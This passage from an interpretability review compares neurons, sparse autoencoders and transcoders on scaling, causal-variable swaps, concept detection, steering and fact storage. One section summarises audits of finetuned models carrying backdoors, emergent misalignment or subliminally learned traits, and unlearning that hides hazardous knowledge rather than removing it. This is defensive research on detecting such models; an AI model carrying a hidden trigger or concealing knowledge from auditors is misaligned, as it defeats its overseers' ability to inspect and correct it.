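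For compressed models, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the original SAEs with SAEs they trained on the pruned models. They also tried pruning the original SAEs themselves. The table shows how much of the variance in the pruned Gemma model's activations each SAE explained in layer 12:

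| Activations | Original SAE | Original SAE with 25% of weights pruned | Newly trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| MLP output | 63% | 63% | 75% |
| Residual stream | 87% | 87% | 88% |

The original SAEs lost little on the residual stream but considerably more on the MLP output. Yet on a test of changing one fact about a city or person while leaving others alone, the original SAE for the MLP output did much better than the new one, scoring 0.55 against 0.19 for a city's country. This could mean that retraining is unnecessary, as Gupte and colleagues argue, but the new SAE scored so low that it may have been a poor one. They didn't test quantization, a common way to compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits.

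Neurons have an advantage over SAEs for following a model through its training. Arora and colleagues point out that learned dictionaries are hard to apply at every stage without extra computation. A developer with 100 saved checkpoints would have to train 100 sets of SAEs, or check that one set works for all of them. With neurons, the developer can run the same attribution on each checkpoint. But descriptions of the neurons may go out of date, because further training changes the weights that determine when a neuron fires.

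### Do larger models need more neurons?

Larger models have more neurons, but a single RelP run scores them all, so the extra neurons add to the compute needed for attribution only by making the model itself larger. The number of neurons researchers have to understand matters more. If a larger model uses many more active neurons, the results could become impractical to read even if computing them is fast.

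Tigges and colleagues' sparsity experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggests that the number of neurons to examine could stay manageable. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent when they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 per cent) in the experts the router chose in each layer.

But the model also has a shared expert in each layer, which processes every token regardless of what the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that, counting the shared expert's neurons, the experiment kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. The model needs fewer than that, since many of the shared expert's neurons could probably be removed too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough to stay within the same increase in loss. So the model is still quite sparse, but the share of neurons it needs is about one and a half times the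 original 7.8 per cent.

In November 2026, inneratom-ai ran the same kind of test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models and six were mixtures of experts. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it had to keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

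| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

From the smaller Gemma 3 model to the larger one, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, while the share needed falls by less than half, so the number needed rises. Part of that rise comes from the larger model having more layers, but the number needed per layer also grows about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

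These results suggest that it will be hard to read everything a large model does at a given token. They matter less for attribution, which is used to find the neurons behind one output, such as the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement. Nobody has yet measured how the size of an attribution circuit for the same task grows across a family of models.

inneratom-ai's limit of a 2.9 per cent increase in loss may also exaggerate the growth, because larger models start with a lower loss and are therefore allowed a smaller absolute increase. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.0, the permitted increases are 0.087 and 0.058. Setting the weaker neurons to zero also removes their average contribution. Replacing them with their averages, or adding a small correction as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, might reduce the number of neurons needed.

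It's also unclear how far results from mixture-of-experts models apply to dense ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router picks a smaller share of the experts. If so, Tigges and colleagues chose a favourable model for studying neurons. But many of the largest models now use mixture-of-experts designs, so the result from Tigges and colleagues could be more relevant to them than a result from a dense model.

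The router may partly explain this. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When it sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that a neuron can seem to have a narrow meaning because it receives a narrow range of inputs. That may not matter for explaining the model's normal behaviour, since the router is part of the model. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

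### Do larger models need larger dictionaries?

If researchers keep the number of features per dimension fixed, the compute needed for SAEs grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. A standard transformer with L layers and d dimensions has about 12Ld² parameters, not counting its vocabulary. SAEs at three places in every layer, with e features per dimension, have 6eLd² parameters, which is e/2 times as many as the model at any size. The compute needed for RelP also grows in proportion to the model's size, so the number of questions in the worked example would be similar for a much larger model.

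However, larger models seem to need more features. Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on models of different sizes in 2024, found that larger models required wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. For a fixed number of active features, the error followed a pattern of roughly this form:

error ≈ A × n^(−b) + E

where n is the number of features, A and b are constants, and E is an error that remains however wide the dictionary is. Such power laws make improvements increasingly expensive. If b were 0.2, for example, halving the part of the error that can be removed would take 32 times as many features. Gao and colleagues also found that b was smaller for larger models, so each doubling of the dictionary helped less.

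Companies have accordingly used very wide SAEs on their most capable models. He and colleagues list SAEs with up to 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, each covering a single layer. Even with a residual stream as narrow as that of Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 34 million features would have about 280 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as all 96 SAEs in the worked example combined.

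When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so a researcher who studies only the SAE's active features still misses information that GPT-4 uses.

Public collections of dictionaries haven't grown in proportion to the models. The main dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have the same two widths for every model, about 16,000 and 262,000 features. The wider one has about 410 features per dimension in the smallest Gemma 3 model but only 49 in the largest, the 27B model. If larger models need more features, the 27B model's dictionaries are probably the least complete.

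The counts of active units for dictionaries and neurons aren't directly comparable. The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 are designed to have between 10 and 150 active features per layer, while Gemma 3 27B needed 4,600 neurons per layer to keep the rise in loss below 2.9 per cent in inneratom-ai's test. The transcoders didn't have to meet that limit. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned and corrected neurons were about as sparse as a transcoder's features and preserved the model's predictions better.

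Training a wider SAE takes more computation but doesn't always produce a better one. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, all trained on the same amount of text, so computation grew in proportion to width. The wider SAEs generally reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe. But most types of SAE became worse at separating concepts and showed more absorption as they got wider. In one test, the researchers ablated a fixed number of features to try to remove an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession. Most wider SAEs did worse on this test, even with more ablations.

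Unlike the other types, Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on this test as they grew and showed only a little more absorption, probably because they have to learn broad features as well as narrow ones. For the other types, using more compute to train a larger dictionary may add rare concepts but split common ones into pieces that are harder to find and control.

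## Which units do better in tests of detection, steering and causal control?

SAEs don't reduce the compute needed for attribution, so training them is worthwhile only if they are more useful than the units already in the model. Researchers have tested this by using the units to change one variable inside a model, to detect concepts in text, and to steer the model's output. SAEs and transcoders have mostly done no better than simpler methods, and often worse. But the simpler methods differ from test to test, and only some of the tests include MLP neurons.

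### Changing one variable

One part of the MIB benchmark tests causal control. Researchers write a small algorithm that the model might be using and look for the units that hold one of the algorithm's variables. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. In 17 + 25, the final digits add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If researchers have found the units that hold the carry, copying those units' values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

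In the multiple-choice tests, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Copying the position from a question whose third choice is right should make the model output the third letter in the original question.

Mueller and colleagues made these swaps in the residual stream. They described its vectors by their plain coordinates (the "neurons" of this benchmark), by SAE features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, or by principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. In each case, the same procedure learned from examples which units to swap. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for the variable instead of choosing from a fixed set of units, and the crude option of swapping the whole vector. These are the average scores across layers, with the best layer in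 brackets:

| Units swapped | Answer position, science questions, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position, questions about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Coordinates | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
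| SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

DAS had an obvious advantage, because it learned its directions for the variable in question. The more surprising result is that SAE features scored 8 to 14 points below plain coordinates on average. (They were within four points of each other on facts about cities.)

In all three multiple-choice columns, SAE features in their best layer did worse than the whole vector in its best layer. This is odd, because the procedure could have selected every SAE feature, which should come close to swapping the whole vector. One possible cause is the reconstruction error. No feature represents it, so it may carry the original answer position through the swap. Learning which units to swap may also be harder with many thousands of features than with a few thousand coordinates, especially for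 the colour questions, which had only about 100 training examples.

The procedure can select any number of coordinates, and a large enough set may give control over a variable such as the answer position even if no single coordinate means anything alone. So the coordinates' good scores show that they gave researchers more control than these SAE features did, but not that they are easier to understand. The test also leaves out the MLP's hidden units.

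The carry results are harder to interpret. Even DAS reached only 65 per cent in its best layer in Llama, and Mueller and colleagues judged the Gemma results to be at chance. They suggest that the models may not have a carry variable at all, or may store it non-linearly. If the models add numbers without a carry variable, no choice of units could score well.

### The late-2025 competition

Arad and colleagues then ran a competition on the same benchmark. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, and it improved significantly on the existing results with two methods that used low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activations. An SAE instead describes a vector with far more dimensions than it started with, so these gains give no new reason to prefer SAE features.

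Three teams entered the circuit track, and combining several scoring methods worked well. One entry averaged the results of three forms of attribution patching and a method that learns which connections to remove. For GPT-2 on the name task, its average faithfulness across circuit sizes was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Exact activation patching had already reached 2.30, so much of the gain could come from correcting errors in the gradient estimates.

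The team that discarded connections with inconsistent signs found circuits that behaved almost exactly like the full model on most tasks. But on the questions about colours in Llama 3.1, their average gap from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. These circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the competition tested ways of scoring units and selecting circuits but did not compare neurons with SAE features.

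### Detecting a concept

Detection is less demanding than causal control, because a unit only has to be active on the right texts, whether or not the model uses it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with standard ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, computer code, toxicity and facts. The standard classifiers included logistic regression, which can give a weight to every coordinate of the activation vector. The SAE classifiers did not outperform them.

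That comparison didn't involve MLP neurons, so Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the tasks with hidden units and transcoder features. For each task, they found the unit whose average activation differed most between the positive and negative training examples, and trained a classifier on that unit alone. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the models, with the two signs of each neuron counted as separate units:

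| Model | Neurons | Transcoder | Tasks won by neurons | Tasks won by transcoder | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 83 | 13 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 87 | 8 | 18 |

Neurons scored higher than transcoders in all nine pairings of a model and a transcoder. The gap shrank when the classifiers could use more units. With 16 units in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, neurons scored 0.925 and transcoders 0.911. The gap also shrank when the researchers didn't separate the signs, from 0.040 to 0.011 for a single unit in the same model. The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently about detecting particular word pairs.

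This is a clear win for neurons, but AUROC may favour them because it rewards units that can rank every text. Suppose a transcoder feature is active on 60 per cent of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones. It never raises a false alarm, but it can't separate the other 40 per cent of positive texts from the negative ones, because its activation is zero on all of them. AUROC counts each tie as half a success, so the feature scores

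0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8

A neuron that makes some mistakes but has a different activation on each text could easily have a higher AUROC. Consistent with this explanation, the gap was smallest for Gemma 3 4B, whose transcoder had about 154 active features per token, compared with about 50 for Llama 3.1 8B. The feature with the lower AUROC might still be the better choice for a monitor that has to avoid false alarms.

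The researchers also chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. Ye and colleagues found that even an untrained model's neurons do well at detection, so a high detection score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept.

All these classifiers need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons can detect harmful text without them. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their automated descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the tokens their output vectors promote. These neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

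Neurons are therefore most useful when labels are scarce. A developer who has thousands of examples of a known kind of harm should probably train a classifier. If a new kind of harm appears and there are only a few examples, the developer could look for neurons with suitable descriptions and use them straight away. SAE features with good descriptions could work too, but only if someone has already trained an SAE for that model.

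### Steering the output

To steer a model, researchers usually add a multiple of some vector v to the residual stream:

new activation = old activation + c × v

Here c sets the strength. The vector can be an SAE feature's decoder direction or a neuron's output vector. It can also come from labelled examples, for instance as the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't.

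AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on two Gemma 2 models. To score well, an output had to express the requested concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were not competitive with either. SAEs also did worse on detection than the best methods, which included taking the difference between two averages. Mueller and colleagues see the steering results as consistent with their own. But AxBench had no neuron baseline, so its results don't show whether neurons steer better than features.

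Part of the problem may be choosing the right feature. AxBench took its concepts from automated descriptions of SAE features and steered with the features that had those descriptions, so a misleading description would lower the SAE's score. In an experiment published in their online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group could steer the model on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, but one turned out not to be specific to blue. The researchers chose the groups to be difficult, so the experiment doesn't show how often descriptions mislead, but it suggests that a failure to steer with one feature is weak evidence against the whole dictionary.

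Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without using labels and steered open-weight models with those neurons' output vectors. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. Their study and AxBench had different baselines and test conditions, so the two results together don't show that neurons steer better than SAE features.

Steering with an output vector also tests only the neuron's output, because the researcher decides when to add the vector. Normally, the neuron adds it only when the text activates its gate. The "John" neuron, for example, might steer a model well but would be a poor detector of text about hacking tools. A neuron could also be a good detector but steer poorly.

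### Finding something nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs have a reasonable reply to most of these results, which is that SAEs are meant to discover concepts researchers haven't thought of, while logistic regression and DAS can only look for a concept that someone has already named. Bricken and colleagues' feature for base64 that encodes ordinary text is a good example, since nobody would have trained a classifier for it in advance.

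This defence works only against methods that need to know the concept in advance:

| Test | What SAEs or transcoders failed to beat | Does this method need a named concept to work with? |
|---|---|---|
| MIB | DAS | Yes |
| MIB | Residual stream coordinates | No |
| 113 classification tasks | Logistic regression | Yes |
| Repeat with hidden units | MLP neurons | No |
| AxBench | Prompting and finetuning | Yes |

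Like SAE features, neurons and coordinates exist before anyone chooses a concept to look for. In the two tests where neurons and coordinates did better than SAEs and transcoders, researchers used the same labels to select units from each basis, so a difference in labels can't explain the result.

Even these two tests only covered concepts that researchers had chosen beforehand, so a dictionary could do worse on them and still contain other concepts that are missing from the neurons. Transcoders' success with word pairs is some evidence for this, although it depended heavily on how researchers trained the transcoder.

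A better test of discovery is to give auditors a model with a hidden behaviour and see whether a tool helps them find it. Shone and Dunlap did this with three kinds of finetuned models:

- models with a backdoor, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears
- models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, causes bad behaviour in general
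- models that acquired a trait through subliminal learning, which means learning from another model's outputs that seem to have nothing to do with the trait

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used these comparisons to identify neurons behind the trained behaviour and build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, which suggests that descriptions of the original model's neurons could be reused. In a separate study, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

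These audits show that neurons can help with discovery too, but auditors may need neither neurons nor SAEs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after finetuning on a narrow subject. The differences on the first few tokens of random text were enough to reveal what the finetuning was about. A neuron or SAE method should therefore beat this simple comparison before it gets much credit for finding the general subject of the training.

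The same result suggests that narrowly finetuned models are easy to audit. A company's normal training changes many behaviours at once, so a worrying one might be much harder to pick out. The fairest test would give auditors neurons, SAE features and plain activation differences for the same models, including some with more varied training.

SAEs may also improve. MIB used dictionaries from 2024, and Matryoshka SAEs have since reduced some of the problems with wide dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes turn-averaged SAEs, which work with averages over a turn of conversation instead of separate tokens. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, so it's too early to count this work in favour of SAEs. But the repeat of the 113 tasks included transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, and neurons still did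 better.

### Describing activations in sentences

A third approach translates the activation into text instead of using a list of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The first model is rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

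This method can find things that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than the baselines did, even without seeing the data that caused it.

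But the descriptions can be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers also check important findings with other methods, including attribution graphs. A description gives researchers a hypothesis in plain language, but they still need units that they can score and ablate to learn which parts of the model produce the behaviour.

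## Which approach finds the units that store facts?

Facts are an attractive target for interpretability because a developer may want to correct an outdated fact or delete a private one without retraining the model. They are also a harder test for single neurons than verb agreement, because there are too many of them. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons, and its training data surely contains many more facts than that, so not every fact can have its own neuron.

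### Knowledge neurons

Researchers were looking for neurons that store particular facts before SAEs became popular. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a text. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, they took several sentences with the answer missing and used integrated gradients (IG) to score each MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin". They kept only the neurons that scored high on most of the sentences, since the others might respond to a particular wording. They called the few that remained the fact's "knowledge neurons".

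Setting these neurons' activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output vectors and adding the new answer's. This sometimes made the model give the new answer, much more often than the same edit to random neurons did.

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, called this account an oversimplification at best. The same methods could also change a model's grammar, such as whether it writes "this" or "these" before a noun. Their edits to facts often didn't carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. They concluded that MLP weights contain complex word patterns that don't amount to knowledge.

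The grammar result is weak evidence on its own, since some neurons could handle grammar and others facts. The failure of edits to carry over to related prompts is stronger evidence. Suppose an edited model says that the capital of Ireland is Cork but still completes "Dublin is the capital of" with "Ireland". The edit has changed one association between words and left a related one unchanged. Alternatively, the model may have several copies of the fact, and the edit reached only one.

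IG can also pick neurons that aren't specific to the fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes 27 "routing" neurons that recur across very different facts. On 20 factual prompts, IG's highest-ranked neurons included an average of 7.3 of them, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Switching routing neurons off improved factual recall by 8 percentage points, so they seem to hinder recall more than they store facts. The samples are small, but the problem is general. Comparing different wordings of one fact won't remove such neurons, because they are active on every wording, so researchers would have to compare different facts.

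### A comparison that favours features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argue that researchers should study facts through SAE features instead. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ParaRel, a collection of simple facts with several wordings of each question, such as which continent Somalia is in. They ablated units and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer:

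fall = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

They located neurons with a method based on IG. For features, they took those whose activation was at least 30 per cent of the highest. The average falls were:

| Units ablated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% |
| Features of the MLP | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% |
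| Neurons | 45% | 43% |

Ablating one feature of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability by about 60 per cent, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron did.

These neurons are the MLP's hidden units, so the study avoids the confusion that weakened some earlier comparisons. But the most successful features come from the residual stream, where one feature can carry the work of many neurons. Suppose four neurons each add 2 to the logit of "Dublin", which would otherwise trail "Cork" by 3. If these are the only two candidates, removing the neurons one at a time gives:

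| Neurons removed | Lead of "Dublin" in logits | Probability of "Dublin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% |

Ablating one of the four neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" by about 4 per cent. If a single feature in the residual stream represents "Dublin" and collects the contributions of all four neurons, ablating it lowers the probability by 95 per cent. The feature is therefore a better target for changing the answer, but the weights that produced "Dublin" are still those of the neurons. The feature may only represent an answer that the model has already retrieved.

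The MLP features are a fairer match for the neurons, and they also did much better. However, some of their lead may come from how Chen and colleagues ablated the features. They set the chosen ones to zero, reconstructed the activation from the rest, and put the reconstruction into the model. The measured fall in probability therefore includes the effect of the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error, which ablating a neuron doesn't introduce. Subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original activation would have avoided this. The size of the error is hard to judge because it's unclear which SAEs they used. They name Gemma Scope as the source, but their dictionaries have 36,864 features, a width that Gemma Scope doesn't include, and they list their own training settings.

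They then tested whether units respond only to the facts they are associated with. They chose five kinds of fact, such as a person's employer or a country's official language, and identified the units associated with each kind. They ran the models on sets of 2,591 facts in which the share of these five kinds rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The features' average activation rose with the share. The neurons' average activation was well above zero even when the share was 0 per cent, and it changed little as the share rose.

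Part of this contrast arises because a JumpReLU SAE sets every weak activation to exactly zero, while a neuron in Gemma 2 nearly always has some small activation. A fairer comparison would test whether the neurons' activations on unrelated facts are strong enough to affect the answer, which an average can't show.

### Erasing private facts

The most practical of Chen and colleagues' tests was to erase private information. They finetuned the models on 1,500 invented facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, with six wordings of each question. To erase a fact through neurons, they set the output vectors of the identified neurons to zero. Their feature-based method, FeatureErase, uses the SAE's decoder to find which positions in the MLP each identified feature relies on, then sets the corresponding output weights to zero. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

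| After the edit | FeatureErase | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions the model fails to answer | 81% | 62% |
| The same questions in other words | 77% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions it answers correctly | 60% | 19% |
| Change in perplexity (how badly it predicts text) | 12.8% | 36.6% |

FeatureErase did better on every measure, and the results for the 9B model were similar. But both methods ultimately delete MLP output weights. FeatureErase uses features to choose which weights to delete, so its success shows that an SAE can guide an edit well. A better way of choosing neurons might narrow the gap.

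The neuron results are also strange. After the edit, the model failed 81 per cent of unrelated questions but only 25 per cent of reworded questions about the private facts it was supposed to forget. An edit that destructive should have damaged the private facts too. The finetuned model may already have done badly on the unrelated questions before the edit, which the measure would not detect because it counts correct answers only afterwards.

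### Changing a city's country but not its continent

Ablation shows that a unit matters for a fact, but a unit whose removal ruined every answer would also pass this test. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also checks whether changing a unit leaves other facts intact. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For a city, these are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

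Suppose researchers think they have found the units that represent a city's continent. They run the model on a text about Tokyo and copy the values of those units into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same swap on "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". RAVEL turns this into three numbers:

- cause = the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the second city's value
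- isolation = the share of swaps that leave the other attributes as they were
- overall score = ½ × (cause + isolation)

Swapping more units usually raises cause and lowers isolation. If researchers swap nothing, cause is near 0 and isolation near 100 per cent, so the score is about 50. A perfect swap of everything would also score about 50. Only a score clearly above 50 shows that a method has separated the attributes.

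Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B by making swaps in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They scored each method on entities it hadn't been trained on, and separately on new prompts:

| Units swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
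| DAS, also trained on isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By this standard, neither SAE features nor plain coordinates separated the attributes to any useful degree. The coordinates' small lead isn't good evidence against SAEs, because the researchers chose the coordinates by training directly on the swaps but chose the features with a classifier that wasn't trained on them. They also trained the SAE on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity.

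Even the best method had trouble with some pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate. This happened with all five methods that learned from labels, so the model itself may partly combine these attributes, in which case no choice of units could reach a perfect score.

Chaudhary and Geiger applied the test to GPT-2 Small and removed one of these unfair differences by selecting features and coordinates in the same way, with a mask trained on the swaps. They used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, and tried to change one attribute without the other. These are the results after layer 1 when they targeted the country:

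| Units swapped | Country changed | Continent kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo Research | 84 and 86 | 24 and 33 | 54 and 59 |
| Bloom's ReLU SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |

Only OpenAI's SAE scored about as well as the coordinates, and after layer 5 it scored slightly lower, at 70 compared with 73. DAS stayed near 95 for the first seven layers, so the model does represent country and continent in separable directions that the SAEs hadn't found.

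But the coordinates weren't very successful either. To change the country, the mask swapped 89 per cent of them, which is close to replacing the whole vector. To change the continent and keep the country, it swapped 12 per cent, which is close to doing nothing, and the continent came out right only 48 per cent of the time. Many pairs of cities share a continent, so swapping everything keeps the right continent for those pairs by chance. The score of 71 may therefore reflect very little separation.

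Reconstruction error explains some of the SAEs' poor performance. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activations with each SAE's reconstructions, without swapping any features, OpenAI's SAE preserved 95 per cent of the model's knowledge of which country each city is in. Bloom's preserved 56 per cent, and one of Apollo's preserved almost none.

Karvonen and colleagues ran RAVEL on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found that Matryoshka SAEs scored highest and ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, scored lowest. SAEs with more than 400 active features per token also tended to score better, perhaps because a stricter limit forces several concepts into one feature. But the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 coordinates, so an SAE with that many active features loses much of the sparsity that makes features easy to study.

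### Why the comparisons disagree

The two studies that seem to contradict each other, by Chen and colleagues and by Chaudhary and Geiger, had little in common:

| | Chen and colleagues | Chaudhary and Geiger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | GPT-2 Small |
| "Neurons" | hidden units of the MLP | coordinates of the residual stream |
| How they chose neurons | a method based on IG | a mask trained on swaps |
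| How they chose features | highest activation | a mask trained on swaps |
| What counts as success in the main test | the right answer becomes less likely | one attribute changes and the other doesn't |

The results don't directly contradict each other, because they involve different neurons. Features could easily be better than hidden units in one model while early SAEs fail to beat coordinates in another. None of the RAVEL results above involve hidden units.

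The choice of measure also affects the results. Chen and colleagues' ablations give higher scores to units with a large effect, which favours features that collect many contributions. RAVEL penalises a large effect if it spreads to other attributes. Chen and colleagues' erasure test is closer to RAVEL because it also counts damage to unrelated facts, and features did well on it. I expect RAVEL would be hard for hidden units too, since the neurons that identify Paris may contribute to its country, continent and language at once.

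The case for features is stronger for changing a model's output about a fact than for finding where the fact is stored. A model stores facts in its weights, and a feature in the residual stream shows only what the model has represented up to that point in its computation. A convincing comparison would score hidden units and MLP features with the same attribution method, ablate both without adding reconstruction error, and report cause and isolation scores.

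### One fact, many neurons

Shone and Dunlap addressed the old objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to interpret. They traced how a model recalls facts by switching neurons off and reading their output vectors with the J-lens. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several paths that researchers can interpret.

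So a fact can be distributed across related neurons. Many of these neurons seem to contribute something general that also helps with other facts. For example, a neuron that promotes "Africa" can help the model name the continent of Somalia, Kenya and Ghana. The state capitals circuit from Arora and colleagues also had separate neurons for Texas and for capitals. This sharing helps explain how a model with 240,000 neurons can store many more than 240,000 facts.

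Several paths to the same fact would also explain why edits often fail to carry over. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks. Neurons found with fill-in-the-blank sentences may therefore help the model recall the fact only in that format, and editing them might not change its answer to another kind of question. Yuheng Chen and several of the same colleagues reported in 2024 that different sets of knowledge neurons, which they called degenerate knowledge neurons, can store the same fact.

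*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) shows how neurons can back each other up, using six neurons that help a model handle "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, apart from some that are always on, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.06 with all six neurons, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 4.56 with none. The strongest neuron alone therefore recovered about 86 per cent of what the group contributes.

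The researchers call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other. They also found that redundancy varies between groups. Facts may not follow the same pattern as "an", but the experiment is a good model for testing them, since trying every combination of neurons is practical for a group this small.

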